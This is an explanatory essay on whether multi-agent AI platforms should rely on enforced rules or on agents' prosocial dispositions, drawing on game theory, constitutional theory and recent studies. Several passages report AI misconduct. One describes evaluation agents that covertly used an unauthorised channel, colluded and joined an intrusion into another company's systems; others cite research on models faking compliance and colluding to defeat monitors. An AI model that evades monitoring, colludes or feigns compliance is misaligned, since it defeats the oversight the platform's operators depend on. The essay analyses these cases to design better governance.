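# Governing AI agents: rules for self-interested agents or reliance on prosocial dispositions

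## The choice between rules for self-interested agents and reliance on goodwill

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to other software, that carries out somebody's tasks with little supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its instructions. Agents already trade, negotiate and allocate resources, and as more agents with different operators interact, somebody has to write rules for them. Political theorists and economists have long disagreed about what a rule-maker should assume about the people the rules will bind, and the same question now applies to programs. Some want rules that work even if every agent pursues only its own gain. Others hold that no rules can cover every case, so agents also need some regard for one another.

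Suppose four firms share a computing cluster, and each deploys an agent to run its jobs. The cluster slows down for everyone once the queue grows too long. An agent that floods the queue gets its own firm's work done sooner, but if all four do so, every firm waits longer than if all had held back. The engineer who runs the cluster can set quotas, prices and penalties but has no say over the agents' goals. One firm may have told its agent to be considerate and another to finish first regardless of the effect on others. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* starts from the same situation, in which agents from different providers share resources on a platform whose designer has little control over their objectives. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that even agents aligned with their operators can come into conflict where the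 operators' interests diverge.

The cluster's quotas and penalties are an institution, meaning a set of rules and their enforcement that governs how agents interact and what consequences their actions have. Informal conventions can develop alongside the written rules or against them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

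### The running example

The cluster is a social dilemma because each agent gains by defecting (here, flooding the queue), yet all are worse off if all defect. The simplest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below apply throughout, with agent A's before the comma and agent B's after it.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
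|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A is self-interested, meaning it chooses whatever gives it, or the party it serves, the highest payoff, regardless of anyone else's. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Together they get 2 points out of a possible 6, so efficiency, the total payoff as a share of the highest possible total, is one third.

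Neither agent has made a mistake, and smarter agents would reach the same outcome. Language models do play this way. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs ranked in the same order. The models averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation).

The two ways out correspond to the two schools. One is for the designer to change the payoffs. If the platform fines agents 3 points for every defection, A gets 2 by defecting on a cooperating partner and 3 by cooperating. With a defecting partner, A gets −2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is now better in both cases, so both agents cooperate and get 3 each, and the platform never has to impose the fine. Any fine above 2 points would have the same effect.

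Mechanism design is the economic theory of choosing rules so that agents who pursue their own goals produce the outcome the designer wants. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes it as "game theory run in reverse", because the designer starts with the outcome and works back to a game that produces it. The designer often lacks information that only the agents have, such as how urgent a job is. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) therefore includes in its definition that the rules should ideally make it in each agent's interest to report its preferences truthfully. Rules are strategyproof if honest reporting is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, but requiring this can reduce efficiency.

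The other solution is to change the agents and leave the payoffs alone. A prosocial agent gives positive weight to others' payoffs as well as its own. Suppose A values a point for B at *w* times a point for itself. If B cooperates, A values cooperation at 3 + 3*w* and defection at 5, so it cooperates when *w* exceeds two thirds. If B defects, A values cooperation at 5*w* and defection at 1 + *w*, so it cooperates when *w* exceeds one quarter. If *w* exceeds two thirds for both agents, they both cooperate and get 3 points each, without a fine or a platform to collect it.

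A little goodwill is not enough to produce mutual cooperation. Between the two thresholds, an agent would cooperate with a defector and defect on a cooperator, so in a stable outcome for a pair of such agents, one gets 5 and the other gets 0. Their total of 5 points is better than the 2 they would get from mutual defection, but the split is hardly fair. An agent with a great deal of goodwill gets 0 every time it is paired with a self-interested one.

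Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, write the same idea slightly differently. Their prosocial agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of the group, its own share included:

*V* = *u* + λ*W*

Here *u* is the agent's own payoff and *W* is the total payoff. A self-interested agent has λ = 0. The weight *w* above equals λ/(1 + λ), so the threshold of two thirds corresponds to λ = 2.

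A fine of 3 points can replace goodwill only if the platform can detect a defection, prove it and collect the fine. Most real agreements are incomplete contracts, which either don't distinguish between all the circumstances that matter to the outcome or can't be enforced in all of them. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, and they treat people's instructions to an AI agent as incomplete contracts too. Huang and colleagues give the example of two firms whose agents build a piece of software together. A contract can forbid an agent to contribute nothing, but it cannot forbid half-hearted work that no one can measure, so two self-interested agents will both work half-heartedly.

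### Hume's maxim and the reply to it

Political theorists have argued over the same choice in governing people. The best-known statement of the case for rules is in David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). Hume reports an established maxim of "political writers" that in designing a system of government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except private interest. The constitution should use that interest to make him serve the public good in spite of his avarice. Otherwise, according to this argument, liberty and property depend on the goodwill of rulers, which is no security at all. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the phrase from Hume. Writers still use "knave" for a purely self-interested actor, and now also use "knight" for a public-spirited one.

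Hume accepts the maxim as a rule of design, but people who quote it tend to leave out his next remark, that it is strange "that a maxim should be true in politics ...". He thought most people are not knaves. The maxim still holds in politics, he argues, because men are more honest in private than in public life, and will go to greater lengths to serve a party than to serve themselves. Honour restrains a single person, but a member of a faction can count on his own side's approval for whatever serves it, and soon stops minding what opponents think. A senate also decides by majority, so if self-interest moves the greater number, the whole body acts as though it had no honest members. An AI agent that acts for a firm is arguably closer to Hume's party man than to his private citizen, because its operator judges its conduct.

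Even so, Hume did not think that interest explained everything. The House of Commons of his day had enough power to take over the rest of the constitution, yet had not done so. He attributed this mainly to the offices that the Crown could give individual members, but also to help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

Niccolò Machiavelli had given much the same advice in the *Discourses* more than two centuries earlier, writing that whoever founds a republic and makes its laws must assume that all men are wicked. In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, the economist Samuel Bowles contrasts this with an older Aristotelian tradition, in which good legislators make citizens good by forming their habits. Bowles also warns against reading Machiavelli as a cynic. Machiavelli wrote elsewhere that men are very rarely altogether bad or altogether good, and he offered the assumption of wickedness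 as a precaution. Later writers treated it the same way. Jeremy Bentham, for example, wanted laws that would make it in each man's interest to do his duty.

According to Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), defenders of strict constitutions justify prudence in one of two ways. They claim either that people become knaves when nothing constrains them, or that harm grows faster than the amount of bad conduct, so a designer should plan for the worst case rather than the average. Only the first claim is about what people are like, so someone who thinks most AI agents are considerate can still accept the second.

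Both versions assume that suspicion does no harm if it turns out to be misplaced. But in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), the economist Bruno Frey argued that laws that treat citizens as knaves may erode their goodwill, an effect known as crowding out. Bowles thinks economists in general made the same mistake by assuming, without much thought, that the effects of incentives and morals simply add together. He concedes that if people really were purely self-interested, there would be nothing to crowd out. *In defense of knavish constitutions*, an article in the journal *Public Choice*, disputes the crowding-out argument. It maintains that political life makes knaves under any constitution, and that constitutions with guardrails against knavery cultivate virtue better than those without.

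It is unclear how much of this applies to software. Human institutions depend on lasting identities and reputations, whereas operators can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent at will. Törnberg concludes that social theory gives designers of AI institutions only a starting point. The condition Bowles concedes matters just as much, because rules can erode an agent's goodwill only if it had some, and whether a language model had any depends on where its apparent goodwill came from.

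### Inherited, trained and prompted prosociality

A language model learns by predicting a huge amount of human writing, in which people keep promises, share, bargain over what is fair and feel ashamed. Further general training turns it into a usable assistant. Inherited prosociality is whatever tendency to cooperate the model gets from this history without being instructed to cooperate. The same writing is full of cheating and threats, so the model can inherit harmful tendencies too. Hammond and colleagues list undesirable dispositions from human data among the risks of putting many agents together.

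Trained prosociality results when a developer chooses cooperative or moral conduct as a target and adjusts the model's weights until the model shows it. Prompted prosociality comes from an operator's instructions to look after the group, and the operator can give the same model the opposite instructions an hour later.

Experiments on one of these sources of goodwill don't necessarily tell us about the others. Huang and colleagues prompted their prosocial agents to maximise the group's total payoff and their selfish agents to maximise their own. They also ran the models with neither instruction. In a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort and no contract, five models averaged 99.5 out of 100 for joint welfare under the prosocial prompt and 0 under the selfish one. Without either instruction they averaged 9.2, nearly all of it due to one older model, GPT-4o. The high score shows that goodwill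 is useful when agents have it and that current models will follow an instruction to be prosocial, but it is very weak evidence about inherited goodwill. The low score doesn't settle that question either, because the same uninstructed models reached 88.7 when they could first negotiate an agreement that nobody would enforce.

Whose cooperation the engineer with the shared cluster needs depends on the kind of goodwill she relies on. Prompted goodwill requires every operator to write the right instruction and leave it in place, while trained goodwill requires every developer to have trained for it. Inherited goodwill is attractive to build on because a stranger's agent would have it without anybody having decided on it. But because nobody decided on it, nobody has specified how strong it is or whom it extends to. Later training for other purposes may also weaken it. *Corrupted by Reasoning*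 (2025), for instance, reports that models with reasoning capabilities behave less cooperatively in social dilemmas. The boundaries between the three kinds are also blurry, since developers shape their assistants' manners during general training and an outside observer sees only the finished behaviour.

### Three positions and what divides them

The position closest to Hume's maxim is that designers should assume agents are self-interested and make it in their interest to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" because it doesn't require agents to care about each other.

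Huang and colleagues defend the opposing position that rules are necessary but leave a loss that only prosocial agents can recover. They argue that developers must therefore build agents that have regard for others.

On a mixed view, the same population contains both self-interested agents ("knaves") and prosocial ones ("knights"), and the rules should suit both. Frey, for example, recommends that human constitutions be strict enough to deter exploitation while still conveying trust.

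Most of their disagreements can be tested against evidence. Rules that withstand strategic behaviour sacrifice some efficiency, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the case for relying on goodwill. That case is weaker if agents have little goodwill or lose it as they become more capable. Even a population that starts out kind may not stay so under selection pressure, because agents with higher payoffs tend to be copied, bought or deployed more often. If incentives crowd out goodwill in language models, as they sometimes do in people, a designer cannot add strict rules to kind agents and expect to keep the benefits of both. Another open question is what training can achieve where rules cannot be enforced, as with the half-hearted work in the software project.

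Another disagreement is partly about values. The payoff table includes only the two players' payoffs, but even perfect cooperation between them can harm others, as when two sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

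## The case for assuming that every agent is self-interested

A designer can believe that most agents are considerate and still write the rules as if none were. Hume took that position on constitutions, and the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended it in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They compare the rule-maker to a client who hires a builder with a good reputation and expects no trouble, but still has a lawyer draft the contract as though the builder were a rogue, because the contract exists to cover fraud. They make the same point with Adam Smith's butcher, who may well be benevolent, though his customers would get their meat even if he weren't.

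### Why a few knaves can justify strict rules

Brennan and Buchanan recommend assumptions more cynical than the evidence supports, mainly because a model of the average agent can underestimate the average harm. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the profit-maximising price, while the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. An economist describing the typical monopolist would put the price halfway between. But with a straight-line demand curve, the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output, so if a profit-maximising monopolist causes a loss of 100, the halfway monopolist causes a loss of 25. The real average is 50, because half the monopolists cause a loss of 100 and the rest cause none. A designer who planned for the typical monopolist would therefore expect only half the harm that occurs.

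Judging harm by the average agent's behaviour understates it by a larger factor when knaves are rarer. Suppose one agent in ten floods the cluster's queue, a full flood does 100 units of harm, and harm grows with the square of the excess. An agent with the average excess would do 1 unit of harm, but the average harm per agent is 10. Something like a square law is plausible for a shared queue, since waiting times climb quickly once the machines are nearly full. So strict rules can be worthwhile even where knaves are rare.

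The arithmetic doesn't fully support Hume's maxim that every agent should be supposed a knave. An agent that did exactly 10 units of harm would be three times as harmful as the average, but only about a third of the way from perfect restraint to full knavery. Brennan and Buchanan themselves claim only that the right assumption lies closer to the worst case than the average does. To justify Hume's maxim, harm would have to rise much more steeply, or strict rules would have to hinder honest agents very little. Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge that this burden can be real. A constitutional ban on budget deficits, for example, would restrain spendthrift politicians but might also stop far-sighted ones from steadying the economy.

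Their other main argument, taken from Thomas Hobbes, is that knaves change how everyone else behaves. In their example, a mildly altruistic player values a dollar for someone else at ten cents. Defecting gains the player $1 if the partner cooperates and $20 if the partner defects. The player will cooperate only if it expects about 90 per cent of its partners to do the same. Otherwise it will defect to protect itself. A population of mostly decent people can therefore end up behaving as if all were selfish. But this depends on the payoffs. In the running prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so self-protection is the weaker motive and the presence of knaves doesn't lead decent players to defect in this way.

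Brennan and Buchanan concede that the factual case for universal self-interest is weaker than some of their colleagues believe. They welcome altruism but say it cannot be "presumed upon".

### Agents from strangers

People who design constitutions can draw on long experience of human behaviour, but the operator of a platform that admits other companies' AI agents has much less evidence of how those agents will behave. Tewolde accepts that moral training and prosocial prompts can help where providers and users choose them. However, the operator of an open platform cannot assume that every agent has received the same moral instruction, or that an agent told to give up payoff will still do so under stronger pressure to optimise. The operator does control how agents interact, including whom an agent meets, what it learns about them and which agreements it can make.

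This argument is strongest for platforms open to anyone. A company that runs all the agents on its own cluster can write their instructions itself, so the premise doesn't apply there.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) distrust training even where a developer has tried to instil good values. They argue that a capable model may acquire goals its developer never intended, and may set its safety principles aside under pressure while appearing to comply. Agents that behave well alone may also drift into collusion when they interact. They propose basing safety guarantees on rules that a platform enforces while the agents run, rather than on training.

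The proposal centres on a "governance graph", a public chart of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. A machine-readable document lists the prohibitions and penalties. One program searches the logs of actions and messages for breaches, and another imposes the penalties. Agents that behave well can regain full standing. The simplest chart has two standings and about three settings to choose, but it punishes a minor pricing anomaly with the same suspension as systematic market manipulation. A chart with four standings allows finer distinctions but requires at least eighteen settings.

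People follow rules partly out of moral commitment, emotion and concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues think AI systems may have no reliable counterpart to these motives, so their approach relies on formal penalties alone. They also argue that rules are easier to check than agents. Vetting 1,000 agents for bad interactions means considering 499,500 pairs, whereas a designer can check the chart once and then monitor the 1,000 agents.

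That comparison makes the rules look somewhat better than they are. The proof that penalties work covers only an agent that deviates alone, whereas collusion involves several agents deviating together. In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on collusion in a simulated market. Monitoring also depends on the agents using channels that the monitor can read, and in the OpenAI case of July 2026 the agents found a channel that nobody had authorised.

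### How large a fine has to be

Pierucci and colleagues' proof requires the penalty to exceed the most an agent can gain by deviating. In the running prisoner's dilemma, that gain is 2 points, so a fine of 2 makes cooperation at least as good as defection, and any higher fine makes it strictly better.

This assumes that the platform catches every defection. If it catches only one in four, a defector pays a quarter of the fine on average, so the fine must be four times as large, or 8 points. In general,

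*F* ≥ *g* / *p*

where *F* is the fine, *g* is the gain from defecting and *p* is the chance of detection. If the platform catches one defection in a hundred, the fine must be 200 points, more than an agent earns in 66 rounds of mutual cooperation.

Wrongly fining cooperators raises the necessary fine further. Suppose the platform still catches 25% of defections but also fines cooperators by mistake 5% of the time. Defecting then raises an agent's chance of a fine only from 5% to 25%, so the fine must be 10 points. A cooperator loses half a point per round on average, a sixth of what it earns. Pierucci and colleagues' condition concerns only the size of the penalty. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from 2026, lists costly enforcement and "punishment cascades" in its abstract among the ways societies of agents can fail. It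 recommends proportional, reversible penalties and denies that such societies simply need more punishment.

Low detection rates are likely where one agent delegates work to others. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that a supervising agent cannot see everything its subordinates have read, may not see their reasoning, and has to spend resources to verify their work. Economists' partial remedy is to pay for results when effort cannot be observed. In the paper's example, the owner of a gold mine cannot tell whether a miner is working hard. A fixed wage leads to shirking and an expected profit of $1,000, while a bonus for finding gold raises the expected profit to about $1,433. Paying for results works only where they are evidence of effort, as they are here because hard work makes a find more likely.

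### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Fines are one way to change the payoffs, and in CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared four others. Under repetition, the same agents keep meeting and remember what happened. Under reputation, partners change but each agent can see its partner's record. Mediation lets agents delegate their decisions to a third party whose plan is public. Contracts let agents agree to pay one another depending on what each does.

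All four can work in the running prisoner's dilemma:

- Under repetition, each agent can threaten to defect for ever once its partner defects. If there is always a four-in-five chance of another round, continued cooperation is worth 15 points on average and defecting is worth 9.
- Under reputation, later partners carry out the same threat after reading the defector's record.
- A mediator can promise to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. No agent then loses by delegating.
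- A contract can require anyone who defects on a cooperator to pay that partner 3 points. Cooperating then pays 3 whatever the partner does, and defecting pays 2 or 1.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a one-off game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, then under each mechanism the players can reach the better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium without empty threats. For repetition and reputation, another round must be likely enough, and the reputation result requires records that also cover a partner's earlier partners.

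The theorem assumes that agents are rational, care only about their payoffs and see past actions accurately. It also assumes that mediators keep their promises and that contractual payments go through. Even then, it establishes only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, and universal defection is still an equilibrium.

The researchers tested six language models, all from 2024 or 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a price-cutting game between two sellers, a three-player game of contributions to a common fund, and a game in which one player entrusts money to another. Every model played against every other, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions. The table gives the average scores, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

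| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, including the records of earlier partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.801 |

CoopEval prompted each model to maximise its own points, so it is a fair test of whether rules can work without goodwill, though not of how much goodwill the models have. Contracts did very well, and scores for repetition, mediation and contracts rose further when Tewolde and colleagues let the higher-earning models become more common.

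The averages hide some unequal outcomes. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if every agent had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. Rules that raise the total can still leave an accommodating agent well behind a shrewder one.

### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

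All four mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, yet contracts scored more than three times as high as the fuller version of reputation. One reason is that agents must find the theorem's good equilibrium for themselves. Under repetition or reputation, an agent that expects others to defect does best to defect too, so doubts about other agents can be self-fulfilling. A well-designed contract removes this problem by making cooperation the better choice whatever the others do.

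Tewolde's own explanation is "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator leaves the agent to decide only whether to delegate. Under a reputation system, by contrast, the agent must interpret a history and guess what it predicts. Uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies appeared in 58 per cent of the models' explanations under reputation, far more than under the other mechanisms.

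Under reputation, the models perversely cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Results improved when records were shorter and when further rounds were less likely, although in theory a shorter expected future should make cooperation harder to sustain.

The procedure also helped contracts and mediation. Each agent proposed a contract or mediator and the group then voted for one, so a single good proposal could be enough even if some agents designed poor ones. In the common-fund game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. The reputation systems included no proposals or vote, so the agents had no chance to agree on what counted as a good record. Tewolde therefore warns that the ranking applies to these implementations and could change with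 others.

The experiment applied every payment automatically, so the contracts were never tested in a dispute. The detection problem would return on a real platform, and contracts might lose much of their advantage where it is hard to establish who did what.

### The problem of punishing copyable agents

Every penalty discussed so far depends on the agent staying around and having something to lose. In CoopEval, the agents lost points, which they had been instructed to maximise. An agent on a real platform may own nothing, and its operator can delete it after a fine and launch an identical copy under a new name. Törnberg warns that this weakens the incentive to protect a reputation and makes sanctions harder to enforce. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly describes agents as temporary programs with no legal entity behind them to hold liable.

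Pierucci and colleagues say that their rules work whatever an agent's internal preferences are, but a fine deters only an agent that counts it as a loss. A fine of 8 points may not deter a model that has picked up a goal unrelated to money. Suspension is more dependable, because an agent that cannot use the cluster cannot pursue any goal there. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for governing knowledge bases that agents share, says that sanctions serve as containment when agents have no memory or their operators are unresponsive. Such sanctions limit the damage an agent can do even if they give it no reason to behave better.

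The simplest reply is to fine the operator, who has money and usually outlasts the agent. An agent that faithfully serves its operator will treat the operator's fine as its own loss, so the earlier calculation still holds. If the agent is unfaithful, the fine at least gives the operator a reason to repair or replace it. Törnberg likewise wants accountability to rest on identifiable people or organisations, with records of what their agents did.

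*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that operator liability alone covers only a small share of the problems. It calls the link between an agent and a responsible human "thin" identity. It says the law will also need "thick" identity, which means sorting AI activity into distinct agents with stable goals and holding the agents themselves to account. Part of the reason is that agents know their own plans and can monitor themselves at no cost, while their operators can do neither. That is a real weakness of operator liability, but holding agents to account is speculative. One model can run as thousands of copies with different instructions, and it is hard to say which of them a court should punish, or what it could take from them.

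Deposits let a platform penalize operators who might otherwise disappear. If the platform catches one defection in four, it can require 8 points in advance and keep them when it catches the agent defecting. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) finds that such deposits have mixed effects. Locking up money that has valuable alternative uses is costly, which weakens the deterrent, although paying interest on the deposit can reduce the problem. In the paper's model, a larger deposit never leads an honest agent to put more effort into quality and may lead it to put in less. Deposits can also shut out small operators, because 8 points is nearly three rounds' income from mutual cooperation.

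A platform can also try to make identities last. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests permanent records of who created each agent, identities that nobody can transfer, and probation for newcomers. Probation works even against an operator who can create new names for free. Suppose that in the running game an agent under a new name earns only 1 point a round for its first two rounds, and there is always a four-in-five chance of another round. A defector gains 2 points now and then expects to lose 2.88 under its new name, so defecting no longer benefits it. But probation also reduces an honest newcomer's expected total from 15 points to 11.4.

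Lasting names are not a complete solution, because an operator can change the model or instructions behind a name. *Tempting the Agent* also identifies conditions under which a better reputation makes cheating more tempting, and concludes that reputation alone may not sustain good behaviour where identities are weakly persistent.

Operator liability is the best of these replies because it puts the loss on someone who can pay and can change the agent. It still requires reliable identification. Deposits are useful mainly where the operator is hard to reach. The engineer can apply operator liability fairly easily on the shared cluster, since she knows the four firms, can bill them and has a log of every job. On a marketplace where anyone can register an agent in seconds, she might have none of this, and her rules would then do more to keep bad agents out than to give them a reason to cooperate.

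## The case for building on prosocial dispositions

The cluster engineer's log records how many jobs each agent submitted and how long they ran, but not whether the agent tried to trim a job before submitting it. Wasteful jobs slow the queue for everyone, but she can't fine agents for them because she can't tell them apart from jobs that had to be large. Even when a platform can identify and bill every operator, some conduct leaves no evidence, and in those cases the outcome depends on what the agents want.

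Huang and colleagues base their case for prosocial agents on this problem. They start from the economic theory of incomplete contracts, derive a theorem about the limits of rules for self-interested agents, and test language models in games where some conduct is hidden.

### How much goodwill cooperation requires

A prosocial agent, as defined earlier, maximises *V* = *u* + λ*W*, its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. In the running prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points and the pair 6, so each agent values it at 3 + 6λ. An agent that switches to defection gets 5 points, but the pair's total falls to 5, so the agent values that outcome at 5 + 5λ. It keeps cooperating if

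3 + 6λ ≥ 5 + 5λ, which means λ ≥ 2

Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium when λ is at least 2. Above 2 it is the only one, because cooperating is then better whatever the partner does. More generally, an agent has no reason to defect from the best outcome when

λ ≥ *g* / *L*

where *g* is what the agent gains by defecting and *L* is what the group as a whole loses. A designer who knows the payoffs can calculate the minimum λ for a given interaction, and Huang and colleagues suggest treating it as a measurable design parameter.

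The formula includes the agents' total payoff but not how they divide it, so an agent with some goodwill may still exploit a cooperative partner. Suppose the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises from 5 to 5.9. The defector now gains 2.9 points while the pair loses only 0.1, so cooperation requires a λ of 29. An agent with a lower λ would take the 5.9 points and leave its partner with nothing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising the total can produce unfair results. This problem does not arise in their experiments, where the outcome with the highest total is also the fairest.

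### What contracts leave out

Economists such as Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of incomplete contracts, and Huang and colleagues collect several reasons from this literature why agreements leave things out. Both parties may observe a fact that neither can prove in court. Covering every unlikely event may cost more than it is worth, and some situations are too complex for any finite contract to describe. Parties sometimes leave a term vague on purpose to keep their freedom of action. Even a clear term may be too expensive to enforce.

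AI agents could weaken some of these reasons. *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raises the question in its title. An agent can draft and read a thousand clauses at little cost, so the expense of writing a contract should matter less than it does between people. But cheaper drafting doesn't make it easier to prove how hard somebody worked.

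Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the theory in 1999. As Huang and colleagues summarise the objection, parties who cannot describe future events may still be able to forecast what those events will be worth, and can then write the contract in terms of payoffs. For example, two firms might agree to build whichever version of a product turns out to be more valuable, without describing either in advance. The argument rests on the assumption that the parties can commit not to renegotiate, and Hart and Moore, among others, disputed the basis for that assumption. Software may make such a commitment easier, because a program can apply an agreement automatically and block later changes. However, the objection concerns events that are hard to describe, and it is much less helpful for effort that only the agent can observe, which is the case Huang and colleagues tested.

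*Get It in Writing*, by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, uses formal contracts to overcome social dilemmas between selfish learning agents. If the agents can see the whole state of the game and have a rich enough choice of binding payments, every subgame perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. Tewolde and colleagues add that some contracts of this kind rule out inefficient equilibria but can divide the gains unequally. The disagreement with Huang and colleagues is therefore mainly about how much is observable.

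The incompleteness of contracts can support a case for better institutions as well as a case for more goodwill in agents. At Foresight Institute's *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment* seminar, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued for a shift away from asking how to embed a particular set of values in AI agents. The seminar instead covered how to extend the institutions people use to manage incomplete contracts so that they include AI agents. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell had already applied the theory of incomplete contracts to instructions for a single agent.

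### The cooperation gap

In the two firms' software project, a contract can detect whether an agent contributes but not how hard it works. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues use a formula that adds a hidden choice of effort to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Applied to the running example, the formula gives these payoffs once a contract has ruled out open defection:

| | B works hard | B works half-heartedly |
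|---|---|---|
| **A works hard** | 2.67, 2.67 | 2.17, 3 |
| **A works half-heartedly** | 3, 2.17 | 2, 2 |

The contract records two agents contributing in all four outcomes, so any fine or bonus applies equally to each outcome and doesn't change how hard the agents choose to work. If both work hard, either can gain 0.33 points by slacking, so the best outcome is not an equilibrium. But when A slacks, B gets slightly more by working hard than by slacking too, so the stable outcome with these payoffs is that one agent works hard and the other slacks.

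Huang and colleagues use the term "cell" for a group of situations that a contract cannot distinguish. They call a cell incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every situation it contains. Suppose that in some weeks the firms' software needs thorough testing, while in others a quick release is worth more, and the contract can't specify which sort of week it is. Any fixed rule will then be wrong some of the time. Hidden effort is a simpler problem, because hard work is always best but no rule can reward it.

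The theorem covers both problems. Let *B* be the highest total payoff possible in a given situation. Let *S*(*M*) be the highest total that self-interested agents can reach there in any Nash equilibrium under rule *M*. The cooperation gap is the average difference between the two, with each situation weighted by its probability:

Δ(*M*) = E[*B* − *S*(*M*)]

The theorem is that Δ(*M*) > 0 for every admissible rule *M*. Self-interested agents will on average fall short of the best total, whatever fines, bonuses, restrictions or recommendations the designer chooses.

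The proof is very short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the key assumption. Huang and colleagues assume that under every admissible rule, situations in which no best outcome is an equilibrium have a positive probability. In those situations even the best equilibrium falls short of the best total, and in all others it can at most equal it, so the average shortfall must be positive. Someone who doubts that rules are insufficient will also doubt the assumption, and the theorem gives no independent reason to accept it.

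Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict social dilemma, where each agent always does better by defecting, either of two conditions is enough for the assumption to hold. The first is that some defection leaves exactly the same evidence as cooperation. The second is that the designer cannot make penalties or rewards large enough to outweigh the temptation to defect. In the running game, a platform that catches one defection in a hundred needs a fine of 200 points. If it can collect only 50 from each agent, self-interested agents will defect even though defection is detectable in principle. Both conditions are easy to imagine on real platforms. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails where a contract can cover everything, or where unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider complete contracts unrealistic.

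A contract may also reward something related to effort when effort itself can't be observed. The mine owner in the previous section couldn't watch the miner work, but a bonus for finding gold still made hard work worthwhile. Similarly, software firms could tie payment to later bug reports. The first condition applies only when there is no such evidence of effort.

The gap may be small. The theorem guarantees only that it is at least the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest loss from any outcome other than the best. In the table above, the best total is 5.33 points and the best equilibrium reaches 5.17, a loss of 3 per cent. A designer can get that equilibrium by forbidding defection and naming one agent to do the careful work. If the other agent then paid that agent a fixed 0.42 points, both would get about 2.58, and neither would gain by changing its effort.

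In the abstract of their May 2026 preprint, Huang and colleagues write of a loss that "no realistic mechanism can eliminate". In the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, they replace "realistic" with "common", a more modest word because it suggests mechanisms in ordinary use rather than every mechanism anyone could practically build. Neither word appears in the theorem, which applies to any rules that satisfy the assumption. In both abstracts, they still draw the same strong conclusion, that developers must build agents to be intrinsically prosocial.

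### When goodwill closes the gap

Goodwill can get agents to work hard when a contract can't. In the table above, an agent that slacks while its partner works hard gains 0.33 points and leaves the pair 0.17 points worse off. Dividing 0.33 by 0.17 gives a threshold of λ = 2, the same as for open defection. Two agents with λ above 2 will both work hard even when nobody is checking.

The main attraction of prosocial dispositions is that they don't depend on detection, because an agent always knows its own effort. No one has to collect fines or risk fining an innocent agent. Goodwill may also guide conduct in situations the rule-maker never foresaw. Huang and colleagues show that adding goodwill is also safe in one respect. If the best outcome is already an equilibrium among self-interested agents, it remains one at any positive λ.

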